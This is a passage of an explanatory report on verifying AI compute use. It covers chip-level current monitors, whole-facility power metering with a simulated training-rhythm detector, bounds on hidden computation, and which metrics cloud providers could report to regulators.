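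The monitor's only information about permitted work comes from its reference, which consists of two sets of recordings. Kimpson fitted the forest to one set and used the other to choose the threshold. He then deliberately damaged the reference to see how the monitor would fail.

An inspector would notice some failures immediately. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which makes such a monitor useless.

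Other failures gave no warning. Kimpson kept the forest trained only on token generation but included idle recordings when he set the threshold. The forest gave idle time such high anomaly scores that the threshold rose above the scores of real training. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. This happened without any cheating, because the inspectors had included idle recordings in the half of the reference used to set the threshold but not in the half used to train the forest.

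An operator could also cheat by training while the inspectors record the reference. Training that made up only a few per cent of the reference was enough to hide some kinds of training later, again without triggering any alarm on declared work. The inspectors therefore have to be sure what the chip is doing while they record, which requires access to code, and the method is supposed to keep that access brief. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead.

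Inspectors can test the monitor by occasionally running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's undisguised training, while the silently failing one flagged 0.17%. This test doesn't catch every failure. When the recordings used to set the threshold included a little training, the monitor still flagged nearly all undisguised training but missed a disguised run completely. Inspectors therefore also need to test it on hidden training that closely resembles permitted work, even though the monitor doesn't learn from such examples.

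The reference also has to cover several days. With a short reference from a single recording of token generation, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Even with the full reference, the disguised run closest to permitted work scored as low as 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Idle recordings largely determined that threshold, and Kimpson warns that the equipment may have distorted them because it had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to record properly.

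### Recognising training or checking a declaration

Gargiulo and Kulp's program raises an alarm when work looks like training, while Kimpson's monitor raises one when work is unlike anything the operator declared, whether or not it is training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly during 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. Kimpson treats an alarm like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

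A classifier is less reliable on legitimate workloads that were missing from the data used to fit it. Kimpson fitted Gargiulo and Kulp's method to their published recordings and applied it to his own. The version fitted to data that included disguised training flagged all of his prompt reading as training. The version fitted without disguised training flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but completely missed one of three disguised runs. Neither version mistook token generation for training. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups recorded at different rates and Kimpson's copy of the method reached only 91% accuracy on the original data.

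A classifier performed almost as well as the monitor once Kimpson fitted it to labelled recordings from the chip it would be used on. It also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of token generation, where the monitor had raised none. Much of the monitor's success may therefore come from having learned the permitted work on the same chip, which a provider can't do for a new customer with a new program.

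For this reason, a classifier suits an ordinary cloud better. Alibaba Cloud's container service, for example, averaged more than 4,000 training tasks a day. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors would need to see code again for every new type of work with its own signature. No provider could arrange that for thousands of changing jobs, and few customers would allow it. Without a reference, the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly.

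Checking a declaration suits a large fleet that serves the same few models for months. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to do this kind of work. A customer who rents 20,000 accelerators and says they are all for inference could offer a reference recording as evidence. However, Kimpson tested only one small model, and a real service with many models and changing demand would need a much larger reference. The operator could also exaggerate how much permitted work it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm that declared work ran.

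The reverse comparison can check a declaration of training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a program trained only on power readings from Llama training runs. It distinguished the training of a different model family, Qwen, from inference. However, the readings came from the chips themselves, not from an external sensor.

### A sensor for every chip

Both experiments used one accelerator, so neither involved chips exchanging gradients or a model served from many servers. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many.

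False alarms also increase with the number of chips monitored. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 an hour. A verifier could ignore alarms unless many chips raise them together, but the experiments can't show how well that would work.

Fitting the sensor requires opening the server. Micsig's *Quick Guide RCP series Rogowski AC current probe* (2024) tells users to switch the circuit off before attaching the coil, so a provider would have to interrupt its service or fit the sensors before the servers go into use. The H200 in these experiments is a plug-in card with a power cable, but many accelerators in large training clusters are modules that draw power through the circuit board beneath them, so there is no cable to put the coil around. Baker and colleagues think that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server to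 include a measuring component between each chip and its power supply.

The sensor must also be protected from tampering. Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe. Even without tampering, his probe missed the current that the card draws through its slot. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras, tamper-evident packaging, and inspections for hidden power cables.

Operators also have reason to be wary of fast current sensors, which could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights and users' text. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do, and that the operator be allowed to open a random sample of the devices.

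Laboratory equipment would be expensive at this scale. Saelig's *Rogowski AC Current Probes* lists models similar to the probe at $1,048 each, and Saelig's *PicoScope 5464E+* lists a four-channel recorder similar to Kimpson's at $7,145. With one probe per chip and four chips sharing each recorder, the equipment would cost about $2,800 per chip, or $85 million for 30,000 chips. By comparison, renting those chips for the 96 days of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $138 million at $2 per chip-hour, a rate Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

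The price could fall a lot. The Manifund project budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil, $200 for a multi-channel converter and $5 each for another type of magnetic sensor. Even with a separate coil and converter for every chip, 30,000 chips would cost about $10.5 million. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they thinned their recordings, so slower equipment would probably be good enough, and it would also produce less data. At Kimpson's 200,000 readings per second, each chip produces about 35 GB a day and 30,000 chips would produce about a petabyte a day, so the verifier would have to process the signal on site and discard most of it.

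A cloud provider that only wants to check its customers has less need for current clamps, except perhaps on bare-metal servers. Clamps are more useful to an outside verifier who doesn't trust the provider, but Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely allow access this close to the chip.

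## Whole-facility power: measurements, simulation and theory

A meter on the cable that feeds a rack, hall or building lets an outsider measure power use without anyone opening a server. As with a current clamp, software in the servers cannot falsify the readings. But the meter records only the combined power of everything the cable feeds, including idle chips, fans and other customers' jobs.

### What servers draw

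*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), but its draw peaked at about 8.4 kW, even in a stress test that kept all its processors busy. The last column of the table scales the results up to 30,000 chips, excluding cooling and the network between servers.

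| Work | Median server power (kW) | Power per GPU (watts) | 30,000 GPUs (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 233 | 7 |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 585 | 18 |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 783 | 23 |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.92 | 990 | 30 |
| Stress test | 8.43 | 1,054 | 32 |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 | 1,275 | 38 |

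Inference can draw about as much power as training. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured power ten times a second on servers with four H100s each. A server answering questions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model levelled off at about 2.8 kW once requests reached 25 a second. That is 80% of the server's rated 3.52 kW, close to the 78% of its rating that the Brookhaven server drew when training a language model. Average power is therefore poor evidence of whether a server is training or running inference.

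Training and inference differ in their power draw when many servers work together. When Vercellino and colleagues spread a fine-tuning job over 2 to 16 servers, the variation in total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when chips work in lockstep. They also cite measurements from commercial clouds by Patel and colleagues, in which training left only about 3% headroom below the rated maximum because the servers peaked together. Inference left about 21%, although individual servers also had high peaks.

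Companies that run large clusters treat these swings as an engineering problem. Choukse and colleagues tested remedies on real hardware and in Microsoft's power simulator. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates a swing of 667 watts per H100 at the grid connection, after losses in the power supplies. At that rate, the power draw of 30,000 chips would swing by 20 megawatts (MW), and that of 100,000 chips by 66.7 MW.

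### From chips to megawatts and back

Converting between chip count and megawatts requires assuming a power draw per chip. The table shows how much the estimate changes with that assumption. A reading of 30 MW could come from about 30,000 H100s training a language model, 51,000 training a classifier in small batches, or 23,500 drawing their full rated power.

A data centre also powers much more than accelerators. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, or about 1,800 watts of capacity per GPU. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 80% of that because more chips at lower power could do more total work than fewer chips at full power. The remaining capacity serves ordinary processors, storage, network equipment and cooling.

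At 1,800 watts per GPU, 30 MW would power only 16,600 GB200s. But Meta's team found that a GB200 delivers about twice the performance per watt of an H100, so this site could do the most computation despite having the fewest chips.

Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently report more power than the racks use, so the company corrects the readings with sensors on the panels that each feed several racks. Cooling needs rise in summer and for short periods exceeded what Meta had planned for. A meter on the whole building includes the extra power used for cooling, so the effect of hot weather could be mistaken for an increase in computing.

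Dividing by rated power produces the opposite error. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 10 MW data centre with 2,840 of their four-GPU servers. Even with every server in use, they drew only about 7.3 MW. Dividing that peak by a server's rated power gives about 2,100 servers, which misses about a quarter of the 2,840.

An inspector who doesn't know the type of chip or the kind of job can't expect to estimate the number of chips from power draw to better than a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to catch a provider that reports 5,000 chips at a site drawing 30 MW, but billing records are far better for a more precise count.

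### A simulated data centre

The timing of power draw is more informative than its level. In a paper published in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the rhythm of a large training run. They had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated one. Its main job used 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They generated 200 power traces with training as the main job and 200 with inference. Each trace covered five minutes at 20 readings a second.

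The training jobs follow the statistical model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each run cycles at its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested link can slow a whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

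They also deliberately made the simulated inference noisy. Its power draw fluctuates more than that of training in the range they searched, so a detector that measured only the amount of fluctuation would flag the inference traces instead of the training ones.

A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency loses a rhythm that drifts. The team therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers follow a faint tone as its pitch changes:

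1. The program cuts each trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It divides each by the median for that piece and takes the logarithm, so a frequency that stands out gets a high value.
3. It looks for the best path through the pieces, choosing one frequency in each. Every move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point.
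4. It compares the path's average score with a threshold that 1% of the inference traces exceed.

The score is:

score = (sum of the values along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of pieces

With this penalty, the path can follow a strong rhythm that drifts, but jumping between random peaks in inference lowers its total score. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best of the 23^36 possible paths without trying them all.

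The tracker detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% with the largest drift the team tried. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with small drift and 23% with moderate drift. A near-ideal test, which was given the exact average spectrum of both kinds of trace, detected every run, so a better detector could improve little on the tracker, at least in this simulation.

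### Two readings a second

These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages power over no more than half a second for each. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading averaged power over a full second, even at 20 readings a second.

The averaging matters because a one-second window always contains one complete cycle of a one-second rhythm. Wherever the window starts, it includes the same mix of high and low power, so the average stays constant. For a rhythm of f cycles a second and a window of τ seconds, the share of the swing that survives is:

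surviving share = |sin(πfτ)| ÷ (πfτ)

If power draw swings once a second, averaging it over half a second preserves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it entirely. A 15-minute average can preserve at most 1/2,800 of the swing, which would reduce a 20 MW swing to about 7 kW. Successive readings would also be 900 cycles apart, so nobody could reconstruct the rhythm from them.

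The figure of two readings a second applies only to meters that don't filter out fast fluctuations. At that rate, a meter can't capture rhythms faster than one cycle a second directly, but they appear in its readings as slower rhythms, which the tracker finds. Many meters have filters to prevent this effect. With a sharp filter, a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range.

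Yearly totals, such as those required by energy-reporting laws, are even less informative. At 990 watts per chip, a 10^26 FLOP run on 30,000 H100s would use about 69 gigawatt-hours over 96 days, roughly a quarter of what the cluster would use if it ran constantly for a year. An inference fleet could produce the same total.

Readings every 15 minutes preserve one clue, the difference between day and night. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation of an inference site, demand rose after nine in the morning and fell after ten at night. A single large pre-training run should draw fairly steady power around the clock. But the daily pattern faded once the inference site was busy 80% of the time, and their simulated training site also had a daily pattern, because people submitted more jobs during the day. Steady power draw over several weeks is therefore weak evidence of training.

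### Rates and costs of concealment

Kimpson and colleagues also considered an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tested eight ways of hiding training, across a total of 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The table shows the most effective of the 46 settings and a stronger variant tested separately. Neither slows data processing, but the model learns less from the data, so the operator needs more computation to reach the same result.

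| | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught within an hour | Runs caught within a day | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective original setting | 55% | 68% | 100% | 267% |
| Stronger variant | 73% | 44% | 87% | 93% |

The daily figures come from a test that combines the scores from successive windows. It ranks each window's score against 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run, which gives the probability p of a score that high occurring by chance. It then multiplies together the values of 1 ÷ (2√p) for all the windows so far and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Without a large training run, each value averages one, so the product seldom grows large by chance. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by five, so five such windows in a row would raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days with inference as the main job, the test raised three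 false alarms.

Longer monitoring would not catch most of the remaining 13% of runs, because their windows score too much like inference for the product of their scores to grow. The penalty in extra computation is the better protection. On H100s, 93% more computation would raise a 10^26 FLOP run from about 70 million chip-hours to 135 million and increase electricity use by a similar proportion.

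But the team measured that penalty on a model with 30 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The penalty fell to 81% when they retuned the training settings, and it could fall further at a larger scale or with a method they did not try.

### How much computation a power trace leaves open

Detecting a training run does not establish how large it is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers, treats size as a separate problem. Its starting point is a simple equation:

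power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter gives only the left-hand side. If the energy per operation halves and the number of operations doubles, the reading stays the same.

On NVIDIA A100s, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. The number format accounts for most of that range, with a 13.5-fold difference between the formats that use the least and most energy. The values being multiplied make nearly a twofold difference because they determine how many transistors switch. The chip's voltage also matters, but the researchers could not control it and assumed a factor of about 1.5. Overhead also varied, with an idle card drawing between 63 and 96 watts depending on what it had just run.

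They express the result as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the power trace cannot exclude, divided by the most the machine could have done in the same period using the declared number format. A β of 0.1 would mean that an operator could hide a tenth of the machine's capacity. Two limits apply to hidden work:

- It has to fit within the energy that an inspector could still attribute to the declared work and overhead.
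- It has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

If h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, then β is the smaller of these two quantities:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ (energy per hidden operation) + slack from overhead

time limit = (1 − h) × (speed of the hidden format ÷ speed of the declared format)

More declared work provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it. The worst case is where these two limits meet, which for an A100 gives β = 1.16. β can exceed one because the hidden work may use a number format twice as fast as the declared one. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, which the researchers consider highly likely for training a frontier model, β falls to 0.66.

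These values are upper bounds that assume every uncertainty favours the operator at once. In an experiment, the researchers produced two runs that used the same amount of energy, although one did extra work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true limit for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure would allow a great deal of extra work that energy use would not reveal.

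More information narrows the bound. Each row in the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded with work throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

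The value of 0.059 is much better, but no inspector could reach it today, because running the declared work again helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for observing that reliably is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about one. The third row is an assumption about what the operator would want to hide, which a meter cannot check. All the rows also assume that the operator did the work it declared.

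By a rough calculation, a cluster of 30,000 H100s could hide a 10^26 FLOP run in about 59 days if β were 0.66, but would need about 22 months if β were 0.059. This assumes that the A100 values apply to such a cluster, which the researchers do not claim.

### Rhythm and size

A training job's power draw keeps its rhythm even if the operator changes how much energy each operation uses, because the chips still have to stop and exchange gradients. A detector can therefore recognise the rhythm without knowing the energy per operation, but an estimate of the job's size depends directly on that figure. The V100 experiment could estimate FLOP to within 10% to 15% because the researcher knew the chip, the number format and the kind of job, and had kept the chips busy.

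Energy use can be a misleading measure of computation even when nobody is hiding anything. Latif and colleagues trained their image classifier twice on the same images, for 200 passes each time, so both runs needed about the same amount of computation. The run with small batches took more than 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours, while the run with large batches took about five hours and used 30. An inspector who estimated computation from energy would have thought the first run was about four times as large.

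The height of the swing is no better as a measure of the number of chips. A 20 MW swing corresponds to 30,000 H100s if each chip's power falls by 667 watts during an exchange, but to about 86,000 if it falls by only 30% of the chip's rated power, as the simulation's training model assumes.

### Other loads with a rhythm

A steady rhythm shows that a machine repeats a cycle, and training is only one possible reason. Kimpson and colleagues tested five non-training loads, including a scientific program that runs in a loop, inference requests that arrive in regular waves, and a chip's own power controller. They tried three detection methods, which used several measures besides the tracker's score. Each method misclassified each load as training in at least 97% of traces.

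A more sensitive meter at the same point wouldn't solve this. One of the five loads did all the computation of a training step and then discarded the weight update, so its power trace matched training exactly although no model was trained. An operator hiding training has no reason to imitate this load, so the main risk is a false alarm at a facility that isn't training.

On a single A100, the team found that the card's power controller produced a cycle in power draw, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. Controllers on separate cards should not stay synchronized, so in a large cluster this cycle should become weaker relative to the signal from training. Large batches of inference, such as evaluating a model on thousands of questions, may be harder to distinguish from training because many servers could repeat the same work together.

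Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of known false signals from their equipment, and the team suggests that inspectors do the same for each facility. Inspectors would need access to the facility to compile the list, and an operator who knew what was on the list could move its training rhythm to a frequency that the inspectors ignore.

Ordinary training also makes detection harder. The compliant site in the simulation mainly runs inference, but a commercial cloud trains models for many customers at once, and a rule with a compute threshold would permit most of those jobs. A detector would pick up their periodic power patterns too, and could not distinguish which customer ran each job or whether any job exceeded the threshold.

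### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Operators have good reasons to remove the power swings that a detector needs. According to NVIDIA, power plants need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and repeated swings can cause resonance and strain equipment. Training steps of one to ten seconds are a particular concern because they repeat at frequencies at which distant parts of a large grid naturally oscillate against each other, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*.

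NVIDIA's GB200 can limit how quickly its power draw changes, keep the draw above a set minimum and delay the drop when work stops. *EasyRider* proposes hardware in each rack that spreads power changes lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more.

Smoothing does not necessarily erase the load's rhythm. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) points out that linear smoothing, in which a swing twice as large comes out twice as large, weakens the rhythm but does not change its basic frequency.

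In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, detection depended heavily on how much a filter weakened the power swings. A filter that removed half of the swing around its own frequency made almost no difference, but filters that removed 90% or more near the middle of the range cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

If rack hardware averaged power over 30 seconds, it would leave about 1% of a one-second swing, or 200 kW of a 20 MW swing. It would also weaken the fluctuations of inference, so the contrast between training and inference might survive. But by the simulation's figures, the remaining fluctuations would be close to the meter's noise, so the inspector would need a more precise meter.

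The simulation does not include a battery or other energy store large enough to flatten the load completely. If a facility had one, an inspector could put a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge with every training step. That works if the store serves a whole building or a row of racks. With a design like *EasyRider*, the meter would have to go inside the rack, and the inspector would lose much of the advantage of measuring from a distance.

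### Slow steps and loose synchrony

The tracker searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but steps in large training runs can take longer. Scher and Thiergart's calculation for Llama 3.1 405B assumed 6.2 seconds per step, and a typical step in Alibaba Cloud's data took about 30 seconds. The main cycle of such runs would fall outside the tracker's range. A power curve close to a square wave also contains weaker cycles at multiples of its main frequency, and the tracker might find one of these, but the team did not test this.

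Extending the search to slower rhythms should be fairly easy. The program would have to analyze longer pieces of the trace, but the meter could take readings less often, since two per cycle are enough in principle. For a 6.2-second cycle, that means one reading about every three seconds.

Training that rarely synchronises is harder to detect. If 30,000 chips trained with DiLoCo in groups of 128, there would be about 234 groups. Once their timing drifted apart, most of their power fluctuations would cancel, and the combined swing would be only about 15 times that of one group. Kimpson and colleagues designed the tracker for synchronous training and excluded runs that don't use it. In a small side test on a single loosely timed run, their three detection methods caught between 47% and 100% of traces.

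### No test at a real facility

The detection rates depend on how well the simulated power resembles real power. For training, the model's rhythm, share of time spent computing and 30% dip come from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues note that Ko and Zhu found the model's curves broadly agree with public traces and the experience of data-centre engineers, but could not test the model quantitatively because whole-facility measurements are proprietary.

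The inference side has weaker support because the team wrote its own simulation and has not compared it with measurements. The 1% false-alarm rate comes entirely from this simulated inference, so it is the least certain number in the study. The team recommends setting each facility's threshold from traces known to contain no training, which would require the operator's cooperation or a trusted period of inspection.

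Existing measurements can't settle whether training can be detected from a whole facility's power draw. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts, because a single card doesn't exchange gradients with others. Latif and colleagues recorded one reading a minute, which is far too slow to show the rhythm. Vercellino and colleagues recorded ten readings a second and published their data, but their largest jobs used 64 GPUs, and they added up readings from the chips and processors instead of using an external meter.

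Their data would still allow an easy first check of whether the tracker works on real training and inference. A proper test needs a fast meter on a cluster of thousands of chips and a record of what the cluster was running. Kimpson and colleagues planned to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but did not yet have the equipment.

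## Which metrics cloud providers could report

A provider can report only what it can read, and a metric is of little use to a regulator if customers can fake it or if it wrongly flags hundreds of jobs. Specialists in AI governance have rated the three metrics on some of these points. Their ratings seem to conflict because the specialists had different kinds of evaders in mind.

### Ratings by specialists

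Heim and colleagues looked at what providers already collect, using interviews and the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Every provider keeps billing records, and some also collect data on power draw and network traffic to keep their machines running well. Heim and colleagues expected that a customer who disguised its power draw would lose a lot of efficiency, and said that disguising network traffic could have the same effect.

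Heim and colleagues also listed two metrics that would give a more direct view of training. Counters inside an accelerator can show how many operations it performed in each number format, which would leave much less to guess than a chip count does. But providers don't usually collect such detailed readings on individual customers, and they would have to explain the practice in their terms of service. A record of changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be better still, because training has to change the weights, but no provider could collect one at the time.

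Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated similar signs as ways to tell training from inference. They rated the number of accelerators "low" and both power draw and traffic within servers "medium". On their scale, "high" means no major technical obstacle remains, "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and "low" means a method is politically intractable or technically very hard. Counting accelerators is neither, and they thought it would take less than a year to set up. The low rating instead seems to reflect how little a count would reveal about the adversary they assumed, a state that controls every customer and can break a large run into jobs that look harmless.

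A commercial cloud is different because its customers are mostly separate companies with their own owners and bank accounts. A customer can divide a training run among several accounts, but it usually can't recruit the provider's other customers. It also has a smaller budget than a state and less reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could afford to spend 20% more to disguise its training. At $2 per chip-hour, that would add about $28 million to a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s. A company would probably rather report the run, unless reporting it would lead to something far worse, such as a ban on it.

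Some ratings do not improve when the adversary is a customer. Traffic within servers is hard to measure when the customer controls the software, whereas a treaty might let inspectors install their own equipment. Scher and Thiergart also rated bandwidth between servers "high", but they meant a physical limit on the links, which a provider could hardly impose on customers who pay for fast links. They describe their ratings as quick estimates, mostly with low confidence, and assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

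In a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms published in April 2026, Ansari ranks billing records among those best suited to domestic regulation and rates power monitoring highly for treaties. Ansari considers billing records ready for use now. Power monitoring is ready only for spotting large computing loads, and needs more engineering before it can tell which loads are AI. Classifiers are ready where customers cooperate but need more work where customers try to evade them.

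The rating for classifiers was generous at the time because it relied on the 95% accuracy that programs reached on the MIT data, where every labelled job was a training job. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, published two months later, support it better. Ansari also noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Kimpson and colleagues have since published one, but only for a simulated site. All these ratings are judgements by a few specialists, and they are much better evidence of what providers record than of how well the records reveal training.

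### What a provider can see

The provider sees the most in a managed service, where it runs the software as well as the machines. If a customer uploads data and asks the service to train a model on it, the provider knows what the job is without a classifier. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to managed services that let customers run what they like on a large number of chips, but not to services that only offer access to a finished model.

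A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on part or all of a physical server. The provider's hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines, assigns accelerators to each one, so the provider always knows how many each machine has. The provider can also measure the server's power and network traffic from outside the virtual machine, but it may not be able to access the chip's own readings. If several customers shared a server, the provider would struggle to separate their power draw, but Heim and colleagues assume that large AI jobs do not share servers.

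With bare-metal rental, the provider loses access to most readings from inside the server. It still has billing records and data from its network switches, and it can meter the server's power supply.

Under confidential computing, the provider cannot see the customer's code and data, but it still knows how many chips it has assigned and can measure traffic and power outside the protected area. The technique might also help with reporting, because the hardware could attest to one fact about a job, such as the amount of computation it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues found little research on doing this for training. Ansari notes that the GPU versions described in the literature did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, though NVIDIA had indicated that support was coming.

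In colocation, the customer owns the servers and rents space, electricity and cooling from the building's owner. The owner normally meters the electricity to bill for it, but may have no record of the accelerators in the racks and no access to the network between them. Requiring the building's owner to report would therefore produce little more than a power figure. Whoever operates the accelerators could be required to report all three metrics, but that company may also be the developer. The electricity bill could then help check the operator's chip count to within a factor of two or three.

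### Readings for maintenance and readings for detection

A provider that already records power and traffic may not record them in a form that shows training. *Moneo* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues) describes a monitoring system used on Microsoft Azure servers with eight A100s each. It reads power, traffic between GPUs and traffic between servers without touching customers' code. To reduce its workload, the system doubles the time between readings whenever a metric's peaks are steady, and it treats scattered low readings as unimportant. A training detector needs those low readings because power falls when chips exchange gradients, so the system's records could miss the regular drops in power that indicate training.

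The names of metrics can also be misleading. In one test of Moneo on a mixture-of-experts model, GPU utilisation, which is the share of time the chip was running any program, averaged about 90%, but the share of its processing units in use averaged only about 20%. Neither number is the utilisation in the formula for FLOP. If a rule required providers to report "utilisation" without defining it, nobody could compare their figures.

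The table assumes that the provider is honest and the customer may not be.

| | GPU count and hours | Data transfer | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already recorded? | Yes, for billing | By some providers, for maintenance | By some providers, for maintenance |
| Clearly definable? | Yes, with a fixed conversion between chip types | Only with a set measuring point and interval | Only with a set measuring point and interval |
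| Hard to falsify? | Very | Fairly, with a possible loss of efficiency | Fairly, with a probable loss of efficiency |
| Reveals customer secrets? | Size and timing of its computing | Little from totals, but model size and layout from flow records | Little from averages, but step length from fast readings |
| Cost to the provider | Very low | Low for counters, higher for flow records | Low for existing readings, higher for new fast meters |
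| Is it training? | No | Possibly, but untested against large inference services | Often, from fast readings |
| How large is it? | An upper limit | Shows which chips work together | A rough estimate |
| Whose is it? | Yes, if the identity checks are sound | Only when matched to an account | Only when matched to an account |

GPU counts are practical to report in nearly every respect, but they don't show whether a customer is training an AI model, which is what a regulator would want to know first. Power draw is the best indicator of training among the three metrics, but useful measurements require a meter that takes readings more often than most billing requires. Data transfer is the hardest to judge because the measurements that reveal the most about the job also reveal the most about the customer's business.

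### Screening by chip count

A chip count can still help to detect training if the provider uses it to decide which jobs to examine. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs large enough to report. It applies a classifier with the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms:

reportable runs flagged = 20 × 0.989 ≈ 19.8

other jobs flagged = 9,980 × 0.0306 ≈ 305

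share of flags that are right = 19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 305) ≈ 6%

Suppose the provider first excludes every job with too few accelerators and hours, which leaves 100 jobs, including all 20 reportable runs. The classifier still flags 19.8 of those runs, but only 80 × 0.0306 ≈ 2.4 other jobs, so about 89% of its flags are right. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are 9,900 fewer jobs it could wrongly flag.

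For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the filter could be 14 million H100-hours, since a run of that size is impossible with fewer. About 6,500 H100s in continuous use would reach that total in 90 days. Because a run may last longer than a quarter, the provider would need to keep a running total for each customer.

This calculation applies rates to whole jobs, although they seem to be rates for 30-second windows. A month-long job contains about 86,000 such windows, so a provider that flagged a job after one suspicious window would flag nearly every long job. The 89% therefore depends on the provider being able to combine the windows so that the false-alarm rate per job stays near 3%.

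The classifier also detects training of any size, while the regulator is looking only for runs above the threshold. If 30 of the 80 other large jobs were permitted training, such as long series of small experiments, the classifier would flag nearly all of them, and only about 39% of its flags would be reportable runs.

The filter can also miss runs, and the classifier cannot recover them. If five of the 20 developers split their runs among accounts that looked small, the classifier would see only 15 runs. The two stages together would then catch about 74% of the reportable total, however good the classifier was on the jobs it saw.

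Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that also makes use of what customers say about their own work:

1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It collects labelled readings from known jobs on that hardware, perhaps together with other providers.
3. It sets simple thresholds or trains a classifier, and tests the result on the labelled readings.
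4. It checks the identity of every customer who wants this hardware and asks what the customer plans to run.
5. It compares these declarations with the classifier's results and investigates where they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

Providers only need to run the classifier on jobs whose customers deny training. If 18 of the 20 developers in the example declared their training runs, 82 large jobs would remain, two of them hidden training. The classifier would probably flag both, along with two or three others. Fewer than half of the flagged jobs would be training, but a provider could easily investigate four or five cases.

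An investigation may be inconclusive. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could show it had trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would then compare the declared work with the chip-hours billed. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a customer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated calculations to save memory. A 50% gap can therefore have an innocent explanation, which a dishonest customer could also use to hide other work.

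### The case for routine reports

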